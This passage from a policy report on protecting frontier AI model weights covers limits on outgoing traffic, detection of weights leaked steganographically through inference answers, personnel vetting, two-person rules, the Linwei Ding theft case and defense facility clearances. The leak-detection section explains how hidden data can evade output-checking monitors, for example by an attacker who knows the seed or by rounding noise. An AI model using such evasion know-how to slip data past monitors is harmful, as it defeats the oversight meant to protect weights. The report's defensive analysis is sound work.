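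Their most extreme method sends only ten bits. A small model outside the protected system drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model inside answers each with a single bit. Of the problems that the small model had failed but a stronger model could solve, the small model then got 23 to 72 percent right on easier tests and 7 to 38 percent on harder ones.

However, most of that gain did not depend on the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did nearly as well on most of the eight tests and slightly better on two. The large model's ten bits added at most about nine percentage points. Rewriting is therefore the more useful result for now, and a customer paying for a frontier model would not accept the ten-bit version instead.

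### What developers have deployed

In May 2025, Anthropic reported that it had limited outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its weights. It called the limits preliminary and experimental, and did not say what rate they allowed. Unusual traffic can trigger a block. The company said the work had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which had already made intrusions easier to detect. It expected to tighten the limits over time until even a thief who had deeply compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before being noticed.

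Anthropic's report also describes temporary access to weights, which expires automatically and requires a second person's approval. The company blocks unapproved programs on employees' devices, which makes break-ins harder but does not restrict the machines that run the model to approved code. The company was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. An inspector would want the list of those exceptions, because a single exempt system may let someone take the weights quickly.

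Anthropic said that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, and that its limits on outgoing traffic were a step toward that kind of isolation. It has since prototyped such isolation. OpenAI said in 2025 that it too protected its weights with controls on outgoing traffic, access controls and monitoring.

### Detecting leaks in a model's answers

An intruder who controls an inference server may not need a separate connection to send data out, because they can hide it in the answers that customers receive. Looking for strange text is not enough to catch this, since the altered answers can read normally.

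A defender can check a model's answer by repeating the calculation that produced it. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should pick the same tokens. In the 2025 scheme by Rinberg and colleagues, the developer records every request, answer and seed, re-runs a random sample on an isolated server and investigates answers that do not match. Checking an answer takes much less time than generating it because the trusted server already has the complete text and can check all the tokens at once.

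Even uncompromised servers sometimes produce different outputs, because accelerators may add numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding and occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed has to hide data within these small differences. On a model with 30 billion weights, the scheme reduced the amount of data that could leak to less than 0.5 percent of what could leak without it, so the theft in the one-terabyte example would take more than 200 days instead of one.

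The result depends on the strong assumptions that the checking server and the records are free of intruders, that nobody can predict which answers the server will check, and that the intruder has no other way to get data out. The paper also gives inconsistent false alarm rates, below 1 percent in its abstract and 0.01 percent in its introduction. If these are the shares of honest answers flagged, a service that checked a billion answers a day would get 100,000 false alarms even at the lower rate.

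In a follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41 to 87 percent of honest answers across four models. They then applied the 2025 criteria as a simple alarm that goes off at the first token rated dangerous. It went off for nearly all honest traffic and completely missed the simpler of two simulated attacks. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence from many answers, so this tests one way to use its criteria.

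The replacement monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. The score rises when an answer contains a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily, and falls otherwise. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. The chance of it ever raising a false alarm is provably at most 1 percent, however long it runs, provided that honest traffic continues to resemble the traffic used to calibrate it. A change in customers' requests or in the serving software, which large developers update often, may require a new calibration.

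In tests on 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each setting, the monitor raised no false alarms. When the attacker did not know the seed, the monitor caught every stream, typically after 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed was much harder to catch. On two of the models, the monitor caught every stream at the fastest of three leak rates but few or none at the slowest. On the other two, which had more rounding differences, it caught almost no streams within 250 answers.

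So far these methods have worked on models much smaller than frontier models. Keri Warr, an Anthropic employee, coauthored all three papers on checking and shrinking answers. A license could require developers to run such a monitor and report how well it performs, but the evidence does not yet support requiring a fixed detection rate.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that the leaks they missed might be slow enough to hinder the theft of a whole model but not of small secrets. An encryption key is such a secret, so an inference server should never hold one in a form an intruder could read. Under the SL5 draft, keys stay in a separate part of the accelerator that the host cannot reach.

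## Vetting, two-person rules and insider-threat programs

Even with technical limits on weights, the people who administer the machines, approve new code and restore backups have unusual power. A license therefore needs rules about who gets these jobs and what each person can do alone. US nuclear plants have worked under such rules for decades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened them after the attacks of September 2001, according to its *Access Authorization*.

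### How a nuclear plant decides who may enter unescorted

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, the company that runs a plant decides who gets unescorted access, and it must have "high assurance" that those people are trustworthy and reliable. The rule also covers security staff, the officials who judge access applications, and anyone who could harm the plant's safety or security by electronic means, including remotely. A rule for AI would need that last category, since an administrator can copy model weights without entering the data center.

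An applicant signs a consent form and discloses their personal history. The company verifies their identity, using their Social Security number, immigration status and fingerprints. It contacts every employer from the past year and the main employers from the two years before that. If an employer doesn't answer within three business days, the company has to find another source. It also reviews the applicant's credit history and criminal record, and questions references who aren't relatives or housemates.

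The applicant then takes a standardized psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews anyone whose scores raise concerns and everyone applying for a critical job. Separate fitness-for-duty rules require drug and alcohol tests before access is granted, at random, after certain accidents and on suspicion. They also limit working hours to reduce mistakes caused by fatigue.

A reviewing official at the company weighs the results and must not grant access until every check is complete. Once workers have access, they must report their own arrests and any worrying behavior by colleagues. They learn to recognize such behavior in a course that ends with an exam. Supervisors review each person every year. The company repeats the credit and criminal checks every five years, or every three for critical jobs such as network administrator. Managers must re-approve the list of people allowed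 into each vital area at least every 31 days.

If the company refuses or withdraws access, it must explain why, accept new information and offer an impartial internal review. The person has no access in the meantime. Other plants can see the refusal and must not admit the person, even with an escort, unless they repeat the whole process. A similar arrangement among a handful of frontier AI companies could end a researcher's career, so an AI license should provide an appeal to someone outside the company.

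### Stricter rules for weapons work

The Energy Department has a more demanding system for people who handle nuclear explosives or the material most useful for making them. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program*, these workers need a federal clearance and must requalify every year. The review includes a medical assessment, a supervisor's report, a management evaluation and a security check. The psychological evaluation includes a test every third year, according to the US Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*.

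Everyone in the program takes random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some posts may require a polygraph. Workers must report their own medical conditions as well as concerns about colleagues. Officials resolve any doubt against the worker. The program is mainly meant to catch people who were reliable when hired but have since developed an illness, a drinking problem, serious debts or trouble handling stress.

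Before adding a job to the program, managers must look for other controls that would make adding it unnecessary, and use them if practicable. An AI developer could similarly remove direct access to weights from as many jobs as possible before vetting the people who still need it.

The US military also forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Two authorized people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Vetting is a prediction about how a person will behave. The two-person rule still works when that prediction is wrong about one of the two people, as long as the other is honest and attentive.

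### Which parts suit model weights

| Nuclear measure | What it is meant to catch | Version for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, employment and criminal checks | False identities, invented careers, past dishonesty | The same checks for anyone who can copy weights or change access rules |
| Credit check | Debts that make bribery easier | The same, plus disclosure of outside jobs and investments |
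| Psychological assessment | Conditions that impair judgment | At most, for a few people who control the weights |
| Drug and alcohol tests | Impairment at work, illegal conduct | Little value against theft |
| Observation by colleagues | Changes since hiring | Training to report hidden jobs, shared badges and unusual requests for data |
| Monthly access list | People who no longer need access | Access that expires automatically after hours or days |
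| Two-person rule | A dishonest person whom vetting missed | Two people in the room, and two approvals for sensitive commands |

Health and drug checks are the part of nuclear vetting that transfers least well to AI developers. Nuclear rules have to prevent accidents and sabotage as well as theft, and an impaired operator can do great harm by mistake. These checks are less useful against model theft, because an engineer who is sober, healthy and solvent can still steal a model.

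A developer also has to decide which jobs to cover. A nuclear materials rule reproduced by FindLaw covers jobs in which someone could steal material alone, with an unauthorized person's help, or by directing or coercing another employee. Applied to AI, this test would cover executives who have never opened a weight file but could order someone to copy one.

### Two people in the room, or two on the command

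Two-person integrity means that nobody may be alone with a protected asset. A colleague standing next to an engineer can stop her from pocketing a disk, but may not notice what a command on her screen does. Dual authorization, which requires a second approval for sensitive commands, can stop the command but not the theft.

Suppose an engineer needs to copy a checkpoint from the training cluster to a research enclave. In her request, she names the checkpoint, the destination, the reason and the date when the copy will be deleted. The system picks one of 20 qualified approvers from outside her team. The approver sees the actual destination on a separate device, asks about anything odd and confirms with a physical security key. The system then makes the copy and keeps a record, which neither person can edit, of both people, their devices, the exact file, the destination, the amount of data and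 the later deletion.

Collusion defeats the rule if the engineer can choose her approver. If each of the 20 has a 1 percent chance of being willing to help a thief, the chance that at least one would is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

If the system picks the approver at random, her chance of getting a willing accomplice falls to 1 percent per request. But she regains most of the advantage if she can cancel and resubmit until the system picks the accomplice. A resubmitted request should therefore go to the same approver, and repeated cancellations should alert the security team.

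The two-person rule also fails when approvers stop reading requests. The security team can measure this by planting improper requests, such as one with a destination outside the enclave, and counting how many the approvers refuse. If an approver catches only half of them, a thief's request has an even chance of being approved. An agency could ask licensees for these results and would learn more from them than from a policy document.

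Under a two-person rule, a thief with one person's stolen credentials still needs a second approval. But if both people approve by clicking a button on their ordinary laptops, an intruder who controls both laptops can give both approvals. Physical keys and a separate display make this harder. The approvals should also come from people, because an AI agent running under an engineer's account is not independent of that engineer.

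An administrator might instead change the approval software so that it records two approvals that nobody gave. The SL5 draft suggests cryptographic split knowledge as one defense. A simple version divides the decryption key K into two shares, A and B, such that

K = A ⊕ B,

where ⊕ combines the shares bit by bit. Either share alone looks like random noise, so a forged approval does not unlock the weights. The complete key still exists wherever the weights are decrypted, so that machine needs the hardware protections too.

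### The draft's five tiers and current company practice

Thiergart and colleagues would assign every job to one of five tiers based on its access to covered models and critical systems. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the US government's background form, and the company would check it against sources that private employers can lawfully use. For the top two tiers, the company would also interview the person and their references.

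| Tier | Main obligations added |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Reporting travel, acknowledging dual authorization |
| 5 | Special rules for people who control weights, restrictions after leaving |

The company would repeat the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest, far more often than nuclear plants repeat credit and criminal checks. Any dual authorization involving weights would have to include at least one person from the fifth tier.

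The draft's rules for rooms may be harder to follow than its rules for commands. All equipment on the isolated research network has to be in hardened rooms called Red Zones, and people can use the network only there. Only people in the fifth tier may enter these rooms unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. If one escort could watch ten researchers, a company with 500 researchers in lower tiers would need 50 escorts per shift. It could promote most of the researchers to the fifth tier, but then it would have to vet hundreds of people as weight custodians even though they never handle weights.

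Some developers already require some form of dual authorization. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to its research model weights needed approval from more than one person and was time-limited. Anthropic has described a similar arrangement for temporary access. A license would have to extend these controls to every route to the weights, including backups and changes to the approval system.

### How Linwei Ding got past Google's controls

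Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to the indictment in the US Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), Google at the time had guards, badge readers, cameras at most building entrances and software that logged certain file transfers. It also compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in, and limited network access from China.

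Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. Prosecutors said he copied text into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him evade immediate detection. In June 2022, a Chinese startup offered him a job as its chief technology officer. He later founded a company in China. He did not tell Google about the job offer or his company. Another employee scanned Ding's badge at his office while Ding was in China.

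Google noticed an upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26, so he did it after signing the statement. Google searched his past network activity only after learning, on December 29, that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. The search uncovered his earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

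A background check on Ding in 2019 could not have found his 2022 job offer. The later warning signs were spread across the company. Network security had the uploads, building security had the badge scans, and managers would have handled outside jobs. An insider-threat program is supposed to bring them together. Google had much of the information it needed but accepted Ding's signature before searching its own records. A license could require the developer to suspend access and review past activity as soon as it finds an unauthorized transfer.

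In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government, but the theft convictions stood (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). If so, Google's controls failed for months against someone far less capable than a trained spy.

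Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). In October, the US sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). A sentence of less than a year is unlikely to deter someone who expects to build a company on stolen technology, so developers have to rely mainly on preventing theft.

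Ding took documents about Google's chips and data-center software, not model weights, so the case is better evidence about protecting algorithmic secrets and hardware designs than about protecting weights.

### Other cases and the record of insider controls

The other recent cases also mostly involve documents. In August 2025, xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The company said he had recently sold about $7 million of its shares, so a check for debts would probably not have flagged him. In February 2026, federal prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing processor secrets from Google and other companies. They alleged that one engineer had signed a statement denying that she had shared anything, and that the group had photographed computer screens, which software that tracks file transfers would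 miss. Neither case involved the theft of a frontier model's weights.

The director of the National Security Agency, Keith Alexander, announced a two-person rule for system administrators after Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as one, took a large collection of classified documents in 2013. A 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general found that the agency had introduced two-person access controls for data centers and machine rooms but did not consistently secure the server racks inside. The audit also found that the agency had not effectively reduced the number of people with privileged access.

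That same year, the FBI searched the home of Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, and seized about 50 terabytes of data. Martin held a clearance and had been taking classified material home for some two decades. His case shows that even government vetting misses people, but not that the two-person rule failed, since most of his thefts happened before the agency adopted it and he may not have needed an administrator's powers.

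There are few direct measurements of how much theft insider-threat programs prevent, because the thefts they miss are rarely discovered later. A period without known thefts can therefore mean either good security or poor detection. Research on individual tools suggests how hard it is to identify insiders. In 2003, the US National Academies considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. They calculated that even if polygraphs were more accurate than the evidence supported, a test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people.

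The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for suspicious behavior. If a company monitors 3,000 employees and the software wrongly flags 1 percent of them each month, investigators will have to look into about 30 innocent people every month. Dual authorization avoids much of this problem because it does not require the company to identify the thief. It is therefore the better candidate for a firm requirement, with behavioral monitoring as support.

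### What private employers may investigate

A nuclear plant's vetting powers come partly from law. Congress gave nuclear licensees access to FBI criminal records, which private employers ordinarily cannot get without specific legal authority. US law bars most private employers from using polygraphs. The Americans with Disabilities Act restricts medical examinations, including psychological tests for disorders, and California generally bars employers from asking about arrests that did not lead to a conviction. Thiergart and colleagues list California's and Illinois's privacy laws among their unsolved problems.

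A licensing statute could remove some of these obstacles by authorizing specific checks for specific jobs. It could also have a government agency search sensitive records and give the company only a decision, so the employer would not see private information. But this would add delay, and even a full investigation is poor at identifying people whom a foreign intelligence service recruits later. Private vetting can still catch false résumés, undisclosed jobs and some obvious conflicts of interest, which would be worthwhile against weaker attackers.

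### Foreign staff and discrimination

Giving access only to US citizens would exclude much of the field. MacroPolo, a research group that tracked AI talent, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China and 37 percent in the United States. Citizenship is also a crude test of loyalty, since Snowden and Martin were both Americans.

Supporters of stricter rules reply that some governments can pressure citizens abroad by threatening their relatives. This is a reason to ask employees about coercion and help those who report it. It is a weaker reason for a ban, because the people it excludes may take their skills to a rival. The nuclear plant rule allows foreign nationals unescorted access. The company must verify their immigration status and document its attempts to obtain credit information from abroad, and then judges each person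 individually. The 2026 export requirement for Anthropic's models instead restricted foreign employees as a group.

Individual review can still discriminate. US law prohibits most employment discrimination based on national origin, with exceptions for some national security requirements. The Justice Department's China Initiative (2018 to 2022) led to several failed cases against scientists and to complaints that prosecutors treated Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion. In the Ding case, a federal judge also found that proof of theft for Chinese companies was not proof of intent to help the Chinese government.

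Written criteria and an outside appeal would reduce the risk. An agency could also require licensees to report refusals broken down by nationality, so that it could investigate unusual patterns. The Human Reliability Program's rule of resolving every doubt against the worker would be hard to defend here because it would count most heavily against people whose foreign records are difficult to check, even when nothing suggests they are dishonest.

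### Surveillance and whistleblowers

Monitoring also affects employees who have done nothing wrong. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples of workers, found slightly higher stress under electronic monitoring and no evidence of improved performance. These systems mostly tracked productivity, so the result is weak evidence about preventing theft, but it suggests that companies should expect monitoring to have drawbacks. A license can limit the burden by requiring detailed records on the systems that hold weights and leaving employees' private accounts and social lives alone.

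The conflict with whistleblowing is more serious. The NIST guidance in the SL5 draft lists disgruntled behavior and conflicts with colleagues among the signs that can precede insider crimes. An employee who keeps objecting to poor safety testing may show both. If the managers she criticizes can use an insider-threat program to suspend her access, they can also stop her from gathering evidence.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI dismissed in 2024, said he had warned its board about weak protection against foreign theft and that this contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the dismissal and accused him of sharing confidential information.

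Some whistleblower protections already exist. A federal trade-secret law protects people who disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel. NRC rules prohibit nuclear licensees from retaliating against workers who raise safety concerns, so nuclear plants operate under both access controls and whistleblower protection.

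An AI license should likewise let employees take documents about safety or security failures to the agency without their employer's approval. It should also require someone independent of the employee's managers to review any suspension that follows a complaint. Neither protection requires looser control of the weights, because a whistleblower can prove almost any failure with documents, logs or test results, without a copy of the model.

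## Facility clearances in defense contracting

The US government assesses a whole company before sharing classified information with it, because an employee can pass every background check and still work for a company whose foreign owner wants its secrets. A favorable finding is called a facility clearance, and it depends on the company's owners, managers and security program as well as its buildings.

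The rules for facility clearances are in the *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them for the Pentagon and 35 other agencies. Its oversight covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of US classified contracts, according to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

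### From sponsorship to clearance

Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor a company for a clearance; the company cannot apply for its own. The company must also need classified information for legitimate government work, be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of honest dealing.

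The company then fills three security posts. A senior manager is accountable for the whole facility and cannot delegate that accountability. A facility security officer directs the protective measures, and another official runs the insider-threat program. One person may hold more than one post, and each holder needs a personal clearance at the same level as the company's. Other directors and major owners must either get clearances or accept a formal board resolution that bars them from classified information.

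These personal clearances take up much of the time. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports that the fastest 90 percent of industry cases averaged 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 for a Secret one in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. DCSA has since begun averaging all cases, which ClearanceJobs says gives 243 days for Top Secret. DCSA can give the company an interim clearance while the investigations continue.

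DCSA also examines foreign ownership, control or influence. The company discloses its foreign shareholders, directors, debts and income on a standard form. A company with foreign investment can still get a clearance if it accepts an arrangement that limits the investor's influence.

| Foreign investor's position | Usual arrangement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minority stake without the right to a board seat | Board resolution | The board formally bars the investor from classified information |
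| Board seat without effective control | Security control agreement | Cleared outside directors join the board, and a security committee oversees classified work |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | Similar oversight, with extra limits on the most sensitive information |
| Effective ownership or control, where the government wants more separation | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the owner's votes, and the owner keeps the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a sale |

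A facility clearance only makes a company eligible to receive classified information. The company needs separate approval to store the information on its premises and to process it on a computer system. About 5,000 of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities hold no classified material, because their employees work with it elsewhere. An AI license could likewise require one finding about the developer and another about each data center that holds weights.

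### Reviews, ratings and the loss of a clearance

A cleared company must report suspicious contacts, damaging information about cleared employees and changes in ownership. It must also report the start of any talks that could reasonably lead to foreign control. This gives DCSA time to act before the deal closes. The company inspects itself at least once a year, and the senior manager certifies in writing that it has corrected the problems it found.

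DCSA carries out its own reviews, usually with notice, though it may arrive unannounced. Reviewers can interview employees in private and examine any area or container under the company's control. They then rate the facility as superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory and set deadlines for fixing weaknesses.

If the weaknesses are serious, DCSA can invalidate the clearance. The company then cannot bid for or win new classified contracts, but it may continue existing ones if the government customer agrees. DCSA can revoke the clearance if the company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. After a revocation, the company must return the classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

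DCSA completes fewer security reviews than Defense Department guidance calls for. The guidance generally calls for a review every 12 or 18 months, and reviewing 12,500 facilities every 18 months would require about 8,300 reviews a year. GAO reports that DCSA completed 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, with 479 staff and $163 million for the whole industrial security mission. In 2023, it completed about a third of the required reviews and asked for hundreds more inspectors and computer security specialists. As of September 2025, the Pentagon had not adopted any of DCSA's proposals.

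DCSA officials say that reviewers find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed. The estimate comes from an agency that wants more staff, but problems plausibly accumulate when facilities go unreviewed. An AI licensing agency would have far fewer companies to visit, but their systems would be much more complicated.

DCSA also depends heavily on what companies tell it. Contractors reported most of the 815 security violations in its records in fiscal year 2025, and the most common type was a data spill, in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. Of the 1,032 open vulnerabilities that reviewers had found by September 2025, 42 percent concerned procedures or training and only 11 percent concerned the security of information systems. The lower figure may mean that the systems are well protected, or that missing training records are easier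 to find than network flaws.

None of these figures measures how often a facility clearance stops a foreign intelligence service. The NSA contractors Edward Snowden and Harold Martin both worked for Booz Allen Hamilton, which had a facility clearance.

### What happened when contractors graded themselves

Defense contractors also hold a great deal of sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings of weapon parts, which the government calls controlled unclassified information. A company can receive it without a facility clearance, but a clause in its contract requires it to follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. The list includes multifactor login, restricted access and prompt repair of software flaws. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement the requirements, and the Pentagon mostly relied on their own assurances that they had.

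In 2019, the Pentagon's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently meet the requirements. Some lacked multifactor login or strong passwords, and some had left known flaws unrepaired. From late 2020, many contractors therefore had to give themselves a score and file it with the government:

score = 110 − points for each unmet requirement.

Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points depending on its importance, so scores run from 110 down to −203. In January 2021, the Massachusetts contractor MORSECORP filed a score of 104. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that the true figure was −142. According to the Justice Department, MORSECORP did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. It paid $4.6 million in 2025 to settle the case.

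The government brought that case under the False Claims Act, which lets it recover up to three times its losses from anyone who makes false claims for federal money. A whistleblower who starts a case receives a share of the recovery. Other settlements over contractors' cybersecurity include:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, $9 million (2022)
- Penn State University, $1.25 million (2024)
- Raytheon and Nightwing, $8.4 million (2025)
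- Georgia Tech's research corporation, $875,000 (2025)

Whistleblowers started all five cases, and the government might otherwise never have learned of the false statements. That is a reason to protect and reward employees who report them. Some of the organizations involved were large and sophisticated, so inaccurate self-reporting is not limited to small firms that cannot afford security staff. But five settlements are not enough to estimate how common false reports are among roughly 200,000 defense companies.

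A self-assessment can also be wrong without anyone lying. The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits outside assessors for the Pentagon, had to meet the same 110 requirements itself, and it admits that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the later outside ones. It blames a conflict of interest, since security staff who report a gap to their managers may appear to be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB has a reason to criticize self-assessment because its existence depends on outside assessment, but here it is describing its own mistake. Security staff at an AI developer would have the same conflict.

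### CMMC and its suspension

The Pentagon established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 and simplified it after complaints about complexity and cost. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the program's three levels. Companies at Level 1 handle only basic contract information and assess themselves every year against 15 requirements. Level 2 applies the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and companies that handle defense-related controlled information need an outside assessment every three years. Level 3 adds 24 requirements aimed at advanced persistent threats, and government assessors check compliance.

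The phase-in began on November 10, 2025, mainly with self-assessments. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due to follow a year later, and the whole program was to be in place by late 2028. GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had not worked out how to handle a shortage of private assessors.

The shortage of assessors was easy to foresee. When the Pentagon issued the program's rules in 2024, it estimated that about 77,000 companies would need an outside Level 2 assessment. Spread over three years, that is roughly 25,500 a year. The Cyber AB counted just over 110 assessment firms in August 2026, so each would have had to complete about 230 assessments a year, or more than four a week. Contractors had obtained about 2,000 certificates since early 2025. The Cyber AB expected there to be enough capacity by the end of 2028, but experts quoted in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors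 to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) said the program needed thousands of assessors.

On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments, four months before they were due to start. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the official announcement, attributes the decision to prohibitive costs and bureaucracy that were driving innovative companies out of defense work. The head of the Small Business Administration said that the program affected more than 100,000 small businesses and that compliance could cost nearly $600,000, as GovCon Wire reported. The Pentagon had earlier estimated that an assessment alone would cost about $4,000 to $118,000. Much of the $600,000 figure is probably the cost of meeting requirements that contractors had already agreed to meet, which suggests that many had not met them.

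The suspension left the 110 requirements and the self-assessments in force, along with some government assessments. A task force reviewing the program received more than 1,100 responses from industry and other groups, and over half of the responses supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the program should rely less on assessments that capture a single moment. By late October, the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)), but the Pentagon was again relying mainly on contractors' own scores.

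Those scores have reached a record high, yet contractors themselves doubt their accuracy, as Poireault (2026) reported in August in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Some companies still want outside certification. In a survey by Redspin, which sells CMMC assessments, most respondents already had Level 2 or were still working toward it (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*).

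The case against self-reporting applies to AI better than the case against outside assessment. Contractors misreported basic measures such as access controls, even though a false report could cost them three times the government's losses. CMMC struggled largely because it covered many small companies, while an AI license would cover only a few rich ones. Davies's objection does apply, because an AI developer that changes its systems every day could be insecure again soon after passing an assessment that is valid for three years.

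### Why a license cannot simply copy the contract

A facility clearance works because the company wants the government's business. The government owns or controls the classified information and pays for the work, and it can withhold both the information and the money. A company that dislikes the rules can turn down the contract. An AI developer, by contrast, makes its own weights, largely with private money, sells their use to millions of customers, and does not need the government's information to stay in business.

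NIST SP 800-171 and CMMC, which set rules for unclassified information, also do not cover the weights of an ordinary commercial model, even if its developer is a defense contractor. This is because the definition of controlled unclassified information in the eCFR excludes information that a private organization keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was created for it.

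The government could put requirements for securing model weights into its own AI contracts. In 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. This would be quick because it needs no new statute, and a developer that wanted the work would have to accept the terms. But it would reach only developers that sell to the government, and the largest could forgo a contract of that size if compliance cost more.

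The government can grant a facility clearance to a company that sells it nothing, and supervise that company's security. Part 117 also covers organizations that receive classified information under a government license or permit, and a Homeland Security program shares such information with operators of critical infrastructure. But these arrangements protect the government's secrets, so a frontier AI license would need a statute that extends this supervision to a company's own property.

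| Subject | What supports the rule in defense contracting | What an AI statute would have to create |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A sponsor needs the company's work | A duty to apply, and a ban on training or using a covered model without approval |
| Inspection | The company must cooperate to keep its clearance | A right to enter, interview staff and read records, including at cloud companies that hold the weights |
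| Owners and managers | The company accepts limits in return for access | Power to vet managers and restrict investors' rights |
| Honest reporting | False Claims Act liability, because the government pays | Civil penalties for false reports, and rewards for whistleblowers |
| Cost of security | The company can recover much of it through contract prices | A decision on who pays, since the developer has no such contract |
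| Loss of permission | The government takes back its information | Power to order the weights sealed, moved or deleted |

Facility clearances offer no real equivalent to the power over weights after a license is revoked. A contractor that loses its clearance gives up the classified material, which largely ends the risk at its site, but a developer that loses its license still has the weights on its servers and perhaps less revenue to spend on guarding them. The statute would have to keep the security duties in force until the developer had deleted the weights or moved them to an approved site.

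False reports need a new remedy too. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, but prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the company knew its statement was false. The False Claims Act requires less proof and covers reckless disregard of the truth, but it applies only to money owed to or by the government. A developer that exaggerated its security to get a license would not ordinarily have billed the government.

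The foreign-ownership arrangements would be easier to adapt. State-backed funds from the Persian Gulf have invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and a license could keep such investors away from weights and security decisions without making them sell their shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can already impose similar terms on some foreign investments, but it acts on particular transactions. A license could cover every investor for as long as the developer held a covered model. Neither tool addresses a foreign government that bribes an American employee.

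A licensing agency would also have less discretion than DCSA. DCSA decides on facility clearances largely by its own judgment of the national interest, and US courts are reluctant to second-guess decisions about access to classified information. A contractor that loses its clearance can often still sell other products, but an AI developer that loses its license could lose its business. A court would therefore expect clear criteria and a fair hearing. Federal administrative law already requires agencies, in most cases, to give a licensee written notice and a chance to comply before starting to revoke a license.

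A license needs penalties short of revocation, and invalidation is one model for them. The licensing agency could block a developer's new training runs and new sites for its weights, while letting it serve existing customers under closer supervision. In defense contracting, the government customer decides whether existing work continues, and a customer that urgently needs the product has a reason to be lenient. The Pentagon could have the same reason if it relied on the developer's models, so the licensing agency alone should make the decision.

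## Security rules for nuclear material

A civilian nuclear company cannot legally run a reactor or hold weapons-usable material without a license, so it cannot avoid the government's security rules by turning down a contract, as a defense contractor can. Private companies may own this material, much as AI developers own their weights, but the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, sets the terms for holding it.

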